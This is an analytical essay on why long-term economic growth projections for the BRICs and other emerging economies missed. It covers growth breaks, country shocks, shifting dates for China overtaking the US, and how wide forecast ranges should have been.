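A rough calculation shows that poor countries can slowly converge with rich ones even if growth rates have low persistence. This seems contradictory, because a poor country has to outgrow the rich ones for decades to converge.

Pritchett and Summers put the typical standard deviation of growth rates across countries at about two percentage points. If a typical country's income is either three times the average or a third of it, which is roughly realistic, and income gaps narrow by 0.7% a year, its income lowers or raises its growth by nearly 0.8 points. That accounts for about 15% of the variance in growth. Income gaps barely change within a decade, so this part of growth persists, but it alone would produce a correlation of only about 0.15 between decades, which is lower than the observed correlations.

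Convergence of 2% a year between all countries would not fit the data. By the same calculation, it would produce growth differences of 2.2 percentage points, more than the entire observed spread, and make growth highly predictable. Convergence that fast is plausible only among countries with similar institutions and policies.

Easterly and colleagues had already described a model in which poor countries can catch up even though high growth rates tend not to last. Technology spreads and drives growth everywhere, while a country's policies determine how far behind the leaders it settles. After a major reform, a country is far below its new level and may grow fast for decades. It then slows to the world's pace even if its policies stay good. This would explain why Botswana and the East Asian tigers kept growing fast when most fast growers didn't, and it fits China's long boom and gradual slowdown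 better than luck does.

Goldman Sachs's 2022 projections also assume that a country's recent productivity record helps to predict its future, through the momentum term that Daly and Gedminas added. This assumption is compatible with the view that fast growth fades, though not with the view that past growth is useless for prediction. With a half-life of five years, a country keeps on average 54% of its initial extra productivity growth over the first decade and 14% over the second. In Pritchett and Summers's main regression, 33% carries over in the first decade.

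China and India actually kept more of their leads than that. China's growth per head was 7.7 points above an average of 2% in 2000–10 and about 3.5 points above it in 2013–23, so China kept a little under half of its lead. India kept about three quarters of a much smaller lead. For 2023–33, the regression predicts growth per head of 3.3% a year in China and 3.9% in India. In 2024 and 2025 China grew about 5% a year and India about 6%, though two years are too few to judge a ten-year forecast.

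## How much of the error came from political and economic shocks?

Political and economic shocks explain much of the overestimation of growth in Russia, Brazil and South Africa. But forecasters already knew about some of the problems behind those shocks, and Russia's growth had slowed before the shocks hit. The bigger mistake was to project growth without allowing for the chance of a serious setback.

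### Growth often changes suddenly

In the 2003 Goldman Sachs model, growth depends on the workforce, investment and the income gap with the US, all of which change slowly. Brazil's projected annual growth therefore stays between 3.3% and 4.2% from 2005 to 2050. Its actual growth fell from 7.5% in 2010 to −3.5% in 2015.

Such breaks are common. In *Looking for a Break*, Kar, Pritchett and colleagues divided each country's history into periods of at least eight years with different average growth rates. A country's first break had to change its annual growth rate by more than 2 percentage points. After that, a break in the opposite direction to the last one had to be at least 3 points, but one in the same direction needed to be only 1 point or more, because a country that already grows fast can't easily speed up by as much again.

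One study found 314 breaks in growth across 125 countries between 1950 and 2010, 156 upward and 158 downward, or roughly one per country every twenty years. At that rate, the four countries in the 2003 projections would have about nine breaks between 2003 and 2050, but the projections include none.

In *The Anatomy of Start-Stop Growth* (2005), Jones and Olken used a stricter statistical test and found only 73 breaks. Average growth in income per head was 7 percentage points lower in the five years after a downward break than in the five years before. This overstates the typical slowdown, because the test tends to miss small breaks. Pritchett and Summers put the median drop after booms of more than 6% a year at 4.65 points. One of their examples is Brazil, where income per head grew 5.2% a year from 1967 to 1980 and then hardly at all for 22 years. They write that nobody in 1980 was predicting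 this.

Jones and Olken also found that falling investment explains less than a third of the drop in growth, and attribute most of the rest to productivity. The 2003 model can't reproduce this, because its catch-up rule keeps a poorer country's productivity growth at or above the US rate. Inflation rose in 33 of the 39 collapses with price data, and a civil war broke out at almost the same time in 7 of 41 collapses.

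Nobody can predict ten years ahead when a break in growth will happen, but forecasters can still set a smooth growth path low enough to allow for the breaks that will probably come.

The next table gives official growth figures, rounded to the nearest half point. India's years begin in April.

| Real growth, % | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017–19 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
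| Russia | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | −2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Brazil | 7.5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 | 1.5 |
| South Africa | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| China | 10.5 | 9.5 | 8 | 8 | 7.5 | 7 | 7 | 6.5 |
| India | 8.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 8 | 8.5 | 5.5 |

### Russia

Russia's growth halved in 2013, when oil still sold for more than $100 a barrel and Russia had not yet invaded Ukraine. Growth was almost two points below the 3.7% projected for that year in 2003, even before the shocks that people usually blame. One year is weak evidence, but the IMF thought at the time that the economy was already running close to full capacity.

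In 2014 Russia seized Crimea and sent forces into eastern Ukraine, and Western governments responded with sanctions. Oil fell from about $110 a barrel in mid-2014 to below $50 early in 2015. In 2019 the IMF estimated that cheaper oil had reduced Russia's growth by a little over 0.6 points a year since 2014, and sanctions by about 0.2 points. Growth in 2014–18 was about 2.7 points a year below the 2003 projection, so together they explain roughly a third of the shortfall. The sanctions estimate is uncertain, and in 2015 the IMF had warned that prolonged sanctions could eventually cost Russia as much as 9% of its GDP.

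The full-scale invasion of 2022 brought much broader sanctions, and that April the IMF forecast that Russia's economy would shrink by 8.5% that year. It shrank by between 1% and 2%, then grew more than 4% in each of the next two years as military spending rose. (GDP counts a tank in the same way as a tractor, so this growth says little about how Russians live.)

Forecasters missed the first shock and then overestimated the damage from the second. Daly and Gedminas's December 2022 projections implied that Russia's economy would shrink by about 1% a year over 2020–23, but it grew by about 1.5% a year.

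A forecaster in 2003 could not have known that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2014, but could reasonably have expected the oil price to collapse again within twenty years. It had collapsed in 1986 and again in 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt. Wilson and Purushothaman named weak institutions and a shrinking population as Russia's problems, but not its dependence on oil.

The bank's paper *The Long-Term Outlook for the BRICs and N-11 Post Crisis* (O'Neill and Stupnytska, 2009) listed Russia among the countries that needed to improve. Two years later the bank nevertheless raised its projection for Russian growth.

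### Brazil

Brazil's recession lasted from the spring of 2014 to the end of 2016 and shrank the economy by about 8%. Its export prices had been falling since 2011. Iron ore, for example, fell from more than $180 a tonne to about $40 at the end of 2015.

Over the same years the government's budget, before interest payments, went from a surplus of about 3% of GDP to a deficit of about 2.5%. The Brazilian economist Fernando de Holanda Barbosa Filho mainly blames policy. He argues that heavy state intervention after 2011 lowered productivity, and that doubts about the public finances then deepened the slump. A corruption investigation at the state oil company Petrobras also held back investment, and Congress removed President Dilma Rousseff in 2016.

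The same slump hit Chile, Colombia and Peru, which depend more on commodity exports than Brazil does. According to the figures in Daly and Gedminas, their growth in 2010–19 was 1.2 to 1.4 points a year below the bank's 2011 projections, compared with 4 points for Brazil. If their shortfall measures the effect of commodity prices and the weak world economy, only about a third of Brazil's came from abroad. This estimate is rough because the countries export different things, but it fits Barbosa Filho's diagnosis.

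The bank had listed the domestic part as a risk. Wilson and Purushothaman devoted a page to Brazil and named public debt of 78% of GDP, low saving and little foreign trade as obstacles to the projected growth.

Goldman Sachs' later chapter *The "B" in BRICs* observed that Brazil had repaired its budget mostly by raising taxes, which left it with a much heavier tax burden than Russia, India or China. But by 2009 O'Neill and Stupnytska counted Brazil among the best performers. High export prices had probably made its finances look healthier than they were.

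### South Africa

The 2003 paper also projected that South Africa's economy would grow around 4% a year over the next decade. Actual growth averaged about 3.5% a year in 2004–13, fairly close to the projection, but less than 1% over the following ten years.

Wilson and Purushothaman saw AIDS as the main special risk for South Africa and assumed that its labour force would shrink by around 1% a year. Treatment then became widely available, and the working-age population grew by more than 1% a year. In the bank's model, a workforce that grows two points faster adds about 1.3 points to GDP growth, so South Africa should have grown much faster than projected. The error in productivity and investment was therefore even larger than the error in growth.

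Electricity shortages are one reason. The South African government warned in a 1998 white paper that demand would outgrow the country's power stations by about 2007 unless more were built. Rolling blackouts began around then, and by 2023 the state power company, Eskom, was cutting supply on most days. Early that year, the South African Reserve Bank estimated that the blackouts would take as much as two percentage points off growth.

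The other reason is what South Africans call state capture, in which private interests gain control of public appointments and contracts. A judicial commission chaired by Raymond Zondo concluded in 2022 that the Gupta family, business associates of former president Jacob Zuma, had done this at several state companies, including Eskom and Transnet, which runs the railways and ports.

Corruption at Eskom also made the blackouts worse, so the damage can't be divided cleanly between corruption and blackouts. But blackouts can't have been the whole problem, because Eskom largely stopped them in 2024 and the economy still grew only about 0.5% that year and about 1% the next.

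The electricity shortage was the most foreseeable shock in the three countries, because the government had published its approximate date. State capture was much harder to predict in 2003, although the bank listed weak institutions as a general danger for developing countries.

### China and India

A large shock doesn't always cause a break in growth. The Chinese property developer Evergrande defaulted in late 2021, and builders started more than 60% less floor space in 2024 than in 2021. But official GDP growth stayed at around 5% because manufacturing and exports grew strongly. Some economists doubt the official figures. The research firm Rhodium Group estimated 2024 growth at 2.4% to 2.8%, which would mean China's slowdown was much more abrupt than the official figures show.

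India has been the steadiest of the large emerging economies. Kar and colleagues found only two breaks in its growth up to 2010, both upward, in 1993 and 2002. Since then its economy has shrunk only in the pandemic. This steadiness would have been hard to guess from the bank's own assessment, Goldman Sachs (2008), which rated India below the other three BRICs on conditions for growth and set out ten reforms it needed to reach its potential.

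### The attempt to score institutions

These ratings were the bank's attempt to measure how well a country's policies and institutions supported growth. O'Neill and colleagues introduced them in 2005 as Growth Environment Scores. They combined 13 measures:

- inflation, the government deficit and foreign debt
- investment and openness to trade
- telephones, personal computers and internet use
- secondary schooling and life expectancy
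- political stability, the rule of law and corruption

They put each measure on a scale from 0 to 10:

Score = 10 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

If life expectancy ranges from 40 to 80 years, a country at 70 gets 7.5 out of 10. The scale was reversed for measures such as inflation, where a high value is bad. The overall score was the simple average of the 13 measures.

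The scores then helped set convergence speeds. Among 133 developing countries, China ranked 16th, Russia 44th, Brazil 58th and India 60th. O'Neill and colleagues said this ranking validated the slower speeds the 2003 paper had given Brazil and India, but India later grew much faster than Russia.

The scores were also misleading outside the BRICs. The bank put Mexico in the group with the fastest convergence speed and Bangladesh in the group with the slowest, but in 2010–19 Mexico grew 2.7% a year and Bangladesh 6.6%. Bangladesh had more room to catch up because it is much poorer, but the bank had expected poor conditions to hold it back.

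Daly and Gedminas dropped the scores in 2022 because the scores explained past differences in productivity growth fairly well but predicted later ones poorly. Other research also links institutions to past growth. *Do economic institutions matter for growth episodes?* (Kar, Raihan and Sen, 2017) finds that countries with better institutions have more successful growth episodes. *Transitions between growth episodes* (Raihan, Kar and Sen, 2018) finds that secure contracts help to explain moves from moderate to rapid growth, while democracy doesn't. Forecasters can't use either result to predict which country's institutions will deteriorate next.

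The scores could hardly have predicted a collapse anyway. O'Neill and colleagues estimated that one extra point on the overall score was associated with about 0.6 percentage points more growth a year. Political stability made up a thirteenth of the score, so a fall from a perfect 10 to 0 would lower the overall score by 0.77 points and predicted growth by less than half a percentage point. By comparison, growth fell by about seven percentage points at the average break Jones and Olken identified.

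Averaging the 13 measures also let high scores offset low ones. In 2005 Russia scored well on education, debt and its budget, but badly on political stability and corruption. Daly and Gedminas now think that a country needs a minimum level of every important condition, and that more of one can't make up for the lack of another. One of these conditions is a reliable electricity supply, but the 13 measures counted telephones and didn't include power cuts.

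The momentum term that replaced the scores relies on recent productivity growth, which is usually high just before a boom ends. In 2011, the term would probably have raised the projection for Russia.

### The missing probability

Wilson and Purushothaman gave no probability that the BRICs would keep the sound policies their projections assumed, and that number matters a great deal.

Suppose a country starts with a GDP of 100. A bank projects growth of 5% a year for 20 years if policy stays sound, and there is a 60% chance that it will. Otherwise growth is 1% a year from the start.

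| | Chance | Growth a year | GDP after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy stays sound | 60% | 5% | 265 |
| Policy fails | 40% | 1% | 122 |
| Average outcome | | 3.4% | 208 |

The average outcome is 22% below the published path, even though the bank's growth model is perfect and the condition is more likely than not to hold. If policy fails at a random point during the 20 years instead of at the start, some of the fast growth happens first, so the average rises to about 233, which is 12% below the path.

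A 60% chance is close to the historical record. Kar and colleagues found 158 downward breaks in growth, which is a rate of about 2.5% per country per year. At that rate, a country has about a 60% chance of going 20 years without one. Upward breaks were just as common, so a forecast that starts from average growth doesn't need to be lowered to account for downward breaks. But if a forecast already assumes successful development, growth has much less room to exceed it than to fall short.

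The condition also makes the model hard to refute. In 2005 O'Neill and colleagues took faster growth than projected as a sign that their approach was conservative, but they also described the projections as what could happen if everything went right. On that reading, a country that grows more slowly than projected has failed to meet the condition, and the model isn't shown to be wrong.

The bank could have avoided this problem by publishing the probability that the condition would hold and a second projection for the case where it didn't. Its 2003 tests of slower catch-up did part of this, but investors still couldn't tell how likely slower catch-up was.

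### When many countries miss together

Some shocks hit many countries at once. Suppose four countries each have the 60% chance of not falling short from the example. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that all four fall short is about 3%. If one event, such as a world financial crisis, decides the outcome for all of them, the chance is 40%. The average total GDP is the same in both cases, but a company that has invested in all four countries to spread its risk is much less safe in the second.

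In 2020 the pandemic pushed growth in all four BRICs below the 2003 projections, with shortfalls ranging from about 3 percentage points in China to 11 in India. In 2009, during the financial crisis, Russia and Brazil fell far short of their projections, but China and India beat theirs, China with the help of a very large government stimulus.

The BRICs also affect each other. In 2005 O'Neill and colleagues noted that growth in these countries was helping to drive the boom in commodity prices. Brazil and Russia exported many of those commodities, so their good performance depended partly on China's. When China slowed after 2011, prices fell and both countries suffered. The model doesn't capture this because it links each country only to the US.

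Breaks in growth also cluster in time. In the 1970s, 61 of the 83 breaks that Kar and colleagues identified were downward. In the 2000s, 23 of 34 were upward, so forecasters who raised their projections around 2011 did so after an unusually good decade for emerging economies.

The weaker decade that followed also had a common cause, according to Daly and Gedminas. World trade grew rapidly relative to GDP from the mid-1990s until 2008, then stalled. They think this explains the slowdown in productivity better than a lack of new technology does. A lack of new technology should have hurt the US and other leading economies most, since poorer countries could have kept copying existing technology, but rich and poor countries both slowed. The argument is plausible, though the after-effects of the financial crisis could have produced the same pattern.

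The bank's 2011 projections were too high for 19 of 24 countries, but many of those misses share a cause, so they are much weaker evidence of a faulty model than 19 separate failures would be. The average shortfall was 0.4 points a year for the rich countries and 1.1 points for all 24. If the rich countries' shortfall is a fair measure of the shocks that hit everyone, those shocks account for a little over a third of the average error. The true share may be higher, because many emerging economies depend more on commodity prices and foreign lending than rich countries do.

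## Why does the date when China overtakes the United States keep moving?

Since 2003, forecasts of when China's economy will overtake America's have ranged from 2026 to 2049. The date moves so much because a small change in the exchange rate, or in the difference between the two countries' growth rates, can shift it by a decade.

All the dates in the table use market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity (PPP), China has been ahead for about ten years. Cebr is the Centre for Economics and Business Research, a London consultancy that ranks the world's economies every December, and Wells Fargo is an American bank.

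| Published | Forecaster | China overtakes the US in |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Goldman Sachs | 2041 |
| 2009 | Goldman Sachs | 2027 |
| 2011 | Goldman Sachs | 2026 |
| 2017 | Cebr | about 2030 |
| 2019 | Cebr | 2033 |
| 2020 | Cebr | 2028 |
| 2021 | Cebr | 2030 |
| Early 2022 | Wells Fargo | 2032 |
| December 2022 | Goldman Sachs | about 2035 |
| December 2022 | Cebr | 2036 |
| 2023 | Cebr | by 2038 |
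| January 2024 | Wells Fargo | 2042 |
| December 2024 | Cebr | after 2039 |
| 2025 | Cebr | 2045 |
| Early 2026 | Wells Fargo | 2049 |
| November 2026 | BRICS+ Thinking | 2044 |

Two of the Cebr dates are approximate. UPI (2017) reported Cebr's 2017 date only as "just over a decade" away, and Commersant lists China as the largest economy in 2038 without giving the year it overtakes the United States.

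Goldman Sachs's 2011 projection that China would overtake the US in 2026, quoted by The Moscow Times, has already proved wrong. Lenz's *When will China's GDP overtake the US?* puts 2026 GDP at about $20.7 trillion in China and $31.8 trillion in the US, so China's economy is 65% the size of America's. To meet Cebr's 2028 date, China's dollar GDP would have to grow about 24% a year faster than America's for two years. The three newest projections all give later dates than the one made in 2003.

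### How to calculate the date

If China gains on the US at a steady rate, the wait is:

Years to overtake = ln(US GDP ÷ Chinese GDP) ÷ (China's real growth − US real growth + real appreciation of the yuan)

The formula uses a logarithm because growth compounds. With China's GDP at 65% of US GDP, the logarithm of the ratio of US to Chinese GDP is 0.43. If China grows two percentage points a year faster than the US and the yuan gains 1% a year in real terms, China gains about 3% a year on the US, and catching up takes 0.43 ÷ 0.03, or about 14 years.

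| China's yearly gain on the US | Years to overtake from 65% | Years to overtake from 78% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 14 | 8 |
| 2 points | 22 | 12 |
| 1 point | 43 | 25 |

China's GDP was roughly 78% of US GDP around 2021. A fall back to 65% delays the overtaking date by six years if China grows three percentage points a year faster than the United States, and by 18 years if it grows one point faster, even if nobody changes their growth forecast.

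The date is just as sensitive to growth. Starting from a GDP 65% the size of the United States', China would catch up in 17 years if it grew 2.5 percentage points a year faster, and in 29 years if it grew 1.5 points faster. Each of those rates is only half a point away from a forecast of 2 points, and growth missed Goldman Sachs's 2011 projections by slightly more than half a point on average.

Forecasters expect China's growth advantage to shrink. Daly and Gedminas project that it will fall from 2.1 percentage points a year in 2024–29 to 0.8 in the 2030s and 0.1 in the 2040s, and that the US will grow faster in the 2050s. At these rates, China's GDP would rise from its actual 64% of US GDP in 2025 to only about 76% by 2050, then fall relative to US GDP.

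Under Goldman Sachs's current growth projections, China overtakes the US only if the yuan appreciates. To overtake by 2050, China would need real appreciation of about 1.1% a year. Any projected date therefore depends on the exchange rate, and exchange rates were among the least accurate parts of the earlier projections.

### Why the date first moved closer

Between 2003 and 2011, Goldman Sachs moved its projected date for China overtaking the United States 15 years earlier, mostly because China's GDP was already far ahead of the projected path. By 2010 it was about 40% of America's, compared with a projected 23%. In the 2003 projections, China's GDP grew almost 5% a year relative to America's, and at that rate going from 23% to 40% would take about 12 years.

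CEBRI, a Brazilian think tank unrelated to Cebr, notes that the 2003 paper projected that China's GDP would pass half of US GDP by 2023. China reached that level in 2012.

The pandemic then brought other forecasts forward. In December 2020, Cebr moved its date from 2033 to 2028, according to DW's *Chinese economy to overtake US by 2028* (2020). Oxford Economics, another forecasting firm, also thought China had coped better than the US, but moved its date by only one year, from 2030 to 2029.

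Cebr forecast that China would grow 5.7% a year until 2025 and then 4.5%, while the US would grow 1.9% a year in 2022–24 and then 1.6% (Fortune, 2021). China's GDP was about 70% of the US's in 2020, so growth alone would not have closed the gap until about 2031. Cebr's 2028 date must also have relied on a stronger yuan or higher Chinese inflation.

The forecast for Chinese growth was quite good. Official figures show growth of about 5.5% a year in 2021–25. US growth was higher than Cebr expected, at about 2.7% a year in 2022–24, but that alone would have delayed the date by only about a year.

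### Why it then moved away

China's economy has grown faster than America's in real terms since 2021, but measured in dollars it has fallen from about 77% of the size of America's to 64%. The breakdown below uses official figures for growth, inflation and exchange rates.

| Cause | Effect on China's GDP relative to America's, 2021–25 |
|---|---|
| Faster real growth in China | +8% |
| Higher inflation in the US | −15% |
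| Weaker yuan | −10% |
| Total | −17% |

American prices rose about 17% over these four years, which raised US GDP in dollars, while Chinese prices hardly changed. The currency of a country with lower inflation often rises, offsetting the difference, but the yuan fell. The inflation gap and the yuan's fall together amount to a real depreciation of about 23%.

Without that depreciation, China's GDP would have reached about 83% of US GDP in 2025. At a gain of two percentage points a year, China would have been nine years from overtaking the US instead of 22. Prices and the currency therefore added about 13 years to the wait, more than Goldman Sachs pushed back its projected date between 2011 and 2022.

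Forecasters themselves give more weight to growth. Daly and Gedminas moved the date from 2026 to about 2035 mainly because they had cut their estimates of China's potential growth, and they attribute most of the projected slowdown to demographics. Lower growth estimates do seem to explain most of that revision. In 2022 they put China's GDP at a little under 80% of US GDP. From that level, China would have overtaken the United States by about 2029 at the growth rates projected in 2011, even without currency appreciation, so its position in 2022 accounts for at most three years of the nine-year delay.

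Cebr's revisions are harder to break down by cause. *World Economic League Table 2023* (2022) records that the projected date moved from 2028 to 2030 and then to 2036. Two years later, the 2025 edition no longer projected that China would overtake the United States within its 15-year horizon. Tahir (2024), in *Asian countries set to propel world economy to double in size*, quotes Cebr's forecasting chief, who blamed weak domestic activity, falling prices and demographics but didn't say how much each mattered.

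The date can also move closer because the outlook for US growth worsens, even if China's does not improve. In the 2026 edition, Cebr again gave a specific date, 2045. This was earlier than it had expected the year before, mainly because it had become more pessimistic about long-term US growth.

Wells Fargo moved its date for China overtaking the United States from 2032 to 2042. FXStreet's *China's rise to the world's largest economy is delayed* (2024), which carries the bank's analysis, attributes the change largely to deflation and a strong US economy, and also mentions a weaker yuan and China's structural problems. According to Action Forex, the bank expected real growth in China of 4.5% in 2024 and 4.3% in 2025, with consumer prices rising 1.5% and 1.8%. Official growth was higher than forecast, at about 5% in both years, but consumer prices barely rose.

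In 2026 the bank moved its date again, to 2049. Action Forex's *China’s Ascension to Top Economy Delayed… Again* attributes the delay to a smaller and older population, persistent deflation and rising debt. The bank assumed in both this forecast and the previous one that the yuan would rise 1% a year, so that assumption didn't cause the delay. It also published results under other assumptions.

| Growth and inflation forecasts | Exchange rate | China overtakes in |
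|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | Yuan rises 1% a year | 2049 |
| Wells Fargo | Yuan follows forward rates | 2038 |
| IMF, extrapolated | Yuan stays about the same | never |
| IMF, extrapolated | Yuan follows forward rates | 2039 |

Forward rates are prices agreed today for exchanging currencies later. If the yuan follows them, the bank's growth and inflation forecasts give nearly the same date as the IMF's. But the choice of exchange rate moves the bank's own date by 11 years. Forward rates mostly reflect the difference between the two countries' interest rates, so the earlier dates aren't necessarily better forecasts.

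The newest projections, from the think tank BRICS+ Thinking, also rely on rising currencies. According to AsiaOne's *Emerging markets will overtake developed economies by 2034, report says* (2026), they show China overtaking the US in 2044 and reaching $46.9 trillion in 2050, against $43.6 trillion for the US, both in 2021 dollars. China's economy would therefore gain on the US economy by only about 1.2 percentage points a year after 2044. At that pace, a 10% error in the relative size of the two economies would move the date by about eight years.

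### The date at purchasing power parity

Measured at purchasing power parity (PPP), China has already overtaken the United States, but the estimated date still varies. Guillemette, using 2021 prices, finds that China has been the largest economy since 2016 and projects that it will remain so until India passes it in the mid-2060s. Cebr's *We forecast that China will be the world's largest economy* (2023) puts the date at 2017, based on IMF data.

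ChinaFile's *Will China's Economy Be #1 by Dec. 31?* (2014) reported that the price survey published in April 2014 suggested China could pass the US by the end of that year, about five years sooner than the IMF had predicted, even though China hadn't grown any faster. The 2016 date that GlobalCapital took from the OECD's 2012 projections matches Guillemette's, but partly by luck, because the two use different price data.

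### Would China stay ahead?

China has about 1.4 billion people and the US has 334 million, so China needs only 24% of US income per head to match the size of the US economy. That share will rise as China's population shrinks. In its 2023 article, Cebr used projections in which China has 590 million people in 2100 and the US has 433 million. China would then need 73% of US income per head.

On these numbers, Cebr projected that China would overtake the US in 2036 and fall behind again in 2057. By 2100 the US economy would be 45% larger than China's. Daly and Gedminas project that China's economy will still be about 12% larger than the US economy in 2075. The two projections put the first overtaking only about a year apart, but they differ on which country will have the larger economy in the 2060s.

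Cebr suggested that a brief lead could make China's government more cooperative, or could tempt it to use that time to take Taiwan. The political scientists Hal Brands and Michael Beckley argue in *Danger Zone* (2022) that powers that expect to decline tend to become more aggressive. If they are right, leaders' beliefs about the date could affect how aggressively they act, even if the date is wrong.

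### Does the largest economy have the most power?

In *Global Trends 2030* (2012), the US National Intelligence Council, which prepares long-range assessments for American policymakers, expected China to become the largest economy a few years before 2030. That now looks very unlikely at market exchange rates. The Council gave this milestone a prominent place in the report, though very little changes when a country goes from 99% to 101% of another's GDP.

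The council also expected Asia to surpass North America and Europe combined by 2030 on an index of power based on GDP, population, military spending and investment in technology. But it thought the US would probably remain "first among equals" even after losing first place in GDP.

Beckley objects to this kind of index in *The Power of Nations* (2018). GDP and military spending measure a country's gross resources, but a government can use only what remains after feeding, policing and protecting its people. These measures therefore overstate the power of populous countries. In the First Opium War, for example, Britain defeated China although China's economy was probably several times larger.

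Beckley multiplies GDP by GDP per head as a rough measure of net resources. He finds that this predicts the outcomes of great powers' wars and disputes over the past 200 years better than gross measures do. It also makes the American lead look very large.

| Measure | China as a share of the US |
|---|---|
| GDP at PPP, 2021 | 123% |
| GDP at market exchange rates, 2025 | 64% |
| GDP at market rates minus $3,000 per person, 2025 | 52% |
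| GDP × GDP per head at market rates, 2025 | 10% |

The row that subtracts $3,000 per person applies Beckley's reasoning directly, with an invented figure for basic needs. It lowers China's share much less than his multiplication does. In the 1840s, feeding the population took up most of China's output, so gross resources far exceeded net resources. The gap is far smaller now that China is a middle-income country.

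Multiplying GDP by GDP per head can also give strange results. Suppose a country has 100 million people who each produce $20,000 a year, and it gains 20 million people who each produce $5,000. Its total output rises 5%, but its score falls 8%. The lower score makes sense only if the newcomers cost more to support than they produce.

A larger economy can also afford more warships and research programmes at the same income per head, because each costs about the same whether 300 million or 1.4 billion people pay for it. China already has the world's largest navy by number of ships and, at PPP, spends nearly as much on research as the US. That is hard to reconcile with China having a tenth of America's power.

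PPP is the better guide to some of this spending, because China pays its soldiers, engineers and shipbuilders in yuan at Chinese wages.

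## How wide should the range of outcomes have been?

A twenty-year growth projection needed a range of about 1.6 percentage points on either side to contain two-thirds of outcomes. Wilson and Purushothaman published no downside range that wide. For example, their slow-catch-up test for China lowered the country's average growth over fifty years by only half a percentage point. Pritchett and Summers also found the range too narrow in later forecasts for China, and urged planners to consider "a much wider range of outcomes than are typically considered".

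### What past decades imply

Pritchett and Summers put the historical average growth of income per head at 2% a year, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If growth rates follow a bell curve, about two thirds of decades fall between 0% and 4%, and nine in ten fall between −1.3% and 5.3%.

The next table places Goldman Sachs's 2011 projections and the actual growth rates on that curve, after subtracting population growth from both.

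| Growth per head a year, 2010–19 | Projected in 2011 | Share of decades at least this fast | Outcome | Share of decades at least this fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 6.9% | under 1% | 7.1% | under 1% |
| India | 5.7% | 3% | 5.7% | 3% |
| Russia | 5.1% | 6% | 1.9% | 52% |
| Brazil | 4.6% | 10% | 0.6% | 76% |

Brazil's and Russia's outcomes were unsurprising. Russia's growth was almost exactly average for a decade, and about a quarter of all decades are as slow as Brazil's or slower. Brazil's income per head did not grow at all in 2014–23, but about one decade in six is at least that bad. The projections were unusual, because they required both countries to have a decade in the top tenth for growth.

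Accounting for each country's earlier growth makes little difference. Ho and Mauro's rule, which allows for regression to the mean, would have forecast growth of about 2% a year for Brazil and 2.8% for Russia. Actual growth in both countries was within one standard deviation of those forecasts.

China's growth was the real surprise, though the bell curve probably exaggerates how rare it was, because extreme growth rates are more common than the curve implies. Rennert, Prest and colleagues (2021) found in *The Social Cost of Carbon* that, over fifty years, income per head grew 7.0% a year in Equatorial Guinea and fell 2.4% a year in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

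### A range for the 2003 projections

Over twenty years, good and bad decades partly cancel out, so the range for average growth is narrower. If growth in one decade has a correlation of one third with growth in the next, the standard deviation of the twenty-year average is:

2 × √((1 + ⅓) ÷ 2) ≈ 1.6 points

The table puts ranges of that size around the 2003 projections. The outcomes are rounded to the nearest half point.

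| Average real growth a year, 2005–24 | Projected in 2003 | Two-in-three range | Nine-in-ten range | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.8% | 4.2–7.4% | 3.1–8.5% | 8% |
| India | 5.9% | 4.3–7.5% | 3.2–8.6% | 6.5% |
| Russia | 3.9% | 2.3–5.5% | 1.2–6.6% | 2.5% |
| Brazil | 3.9% | 2.3–5.5% | 1.2–6.6% | 2% |

Two of the four outcomes fall inside the narrower range and all four fall inside the wider one, which is about how many good ranges should capture. So the bank could have kept its central projections and still covered all four outcomes with the wider range.

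Under the wider range for Brazil, its economy could grow by anything from 27% to 260% in twenty years. Even a range this wide would have been useful, because an investor who saw it would have known not to build a business plan that worked only at 4% growth. A range for GDP in dollars would have to be wider still, to cover errors in the exchange rate as well.

The same method works less well for the OECD's 2012 projections. Over the 14 years to 2025, it gives a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. Four of the six emerging economies grew within that distance of their projected rates, while Brazil and South Africa missed by about three points, roughly the limit of the nine-in-ten range. But all six grew more slowly than projected, and a wider range doesn't correct central projections that are too high.

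### A statistical model of long-run growth

Fifty years is too long for this simple calculation, because the growth of the richest countries could change. Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, built a model that allows for this. They used data on income per head in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017, and first smoothed out movements shorter than about 15 years so that recessions and recoveries would not affect the results.

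The model then splits each country's income into two parts:

ln(income per head of country i in year t) = f(t) + c(i, t)

The first part, f, is the same for every country and follows average income in the rich countries. Its growth rate drifts and can stay above or below its long-run average for decades. The second part, c, is the country's distance from f. Because the equation uses logarithms, a country with half the rich-country average income has a c of about −0.7.

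In the long run, c moves back towards the same average for every country, a little over half of rich-country income. The gap between a country and that average typically has a half-life of 233 years, so only about 14% of it closes in fifty years. Poorer countries tend to move faster but less predictably.

The model also sorts countries into groups whose incomes tend to move together. Müller and colleagues didn't specify the groups in advance, but most of the estimated groups are familiar, such as former Soviet-bloc countries and fast-growing Asian economies.

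They then used the model to calculate the probabilities of different growth paths. The table gives the ranges that contain about two thirds of the probability.

| Average growth in income per head a year | Next 50 years | Next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| World | 1.0–3.0% | 1.1–3.0% |
| OECD countries | 0.7–2.6% | 0.8–2.6% |
| All other countries | 1.1–3.1% | 1.1–3.0% |
| Former Soviet bloc | 0.5–3.1% | 0.7–2.9% |
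| United States | 0.6–2.7% | 0.7–2.6% |

After fifty years, average world income is 1.7 times its starting level at the bottom of the range and 4.4 times at the top. Combining many countries narrows the range only a little, because they all share f.

For single countries, the fifty-year range for growth is 2.7 percentage points wide on average, more than five times the half-point difference in the 2003 test for China. The hundred-year range for growth is narrower, at 2.2 points, but the range for income keeps widening, with the top about four times the bottom after fifty years and nine times after a hundred.

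The OECD's 2012 projections imply that China's income per head would grow about 4.2% a year from 2011 to 2060. In this model, China's central projection for the fifty years after 2017 is about 1.9% a year, the same as for f. A typical 90% range is about five percentage points wide, so the OECD's path would be near the top of it. The comparison is a little unfair to the OECD, because its path includes China's fast growth in 2011–17. The model's projection for China is also unusually pessimistic, because it assumes the country has already done most of its catching up.

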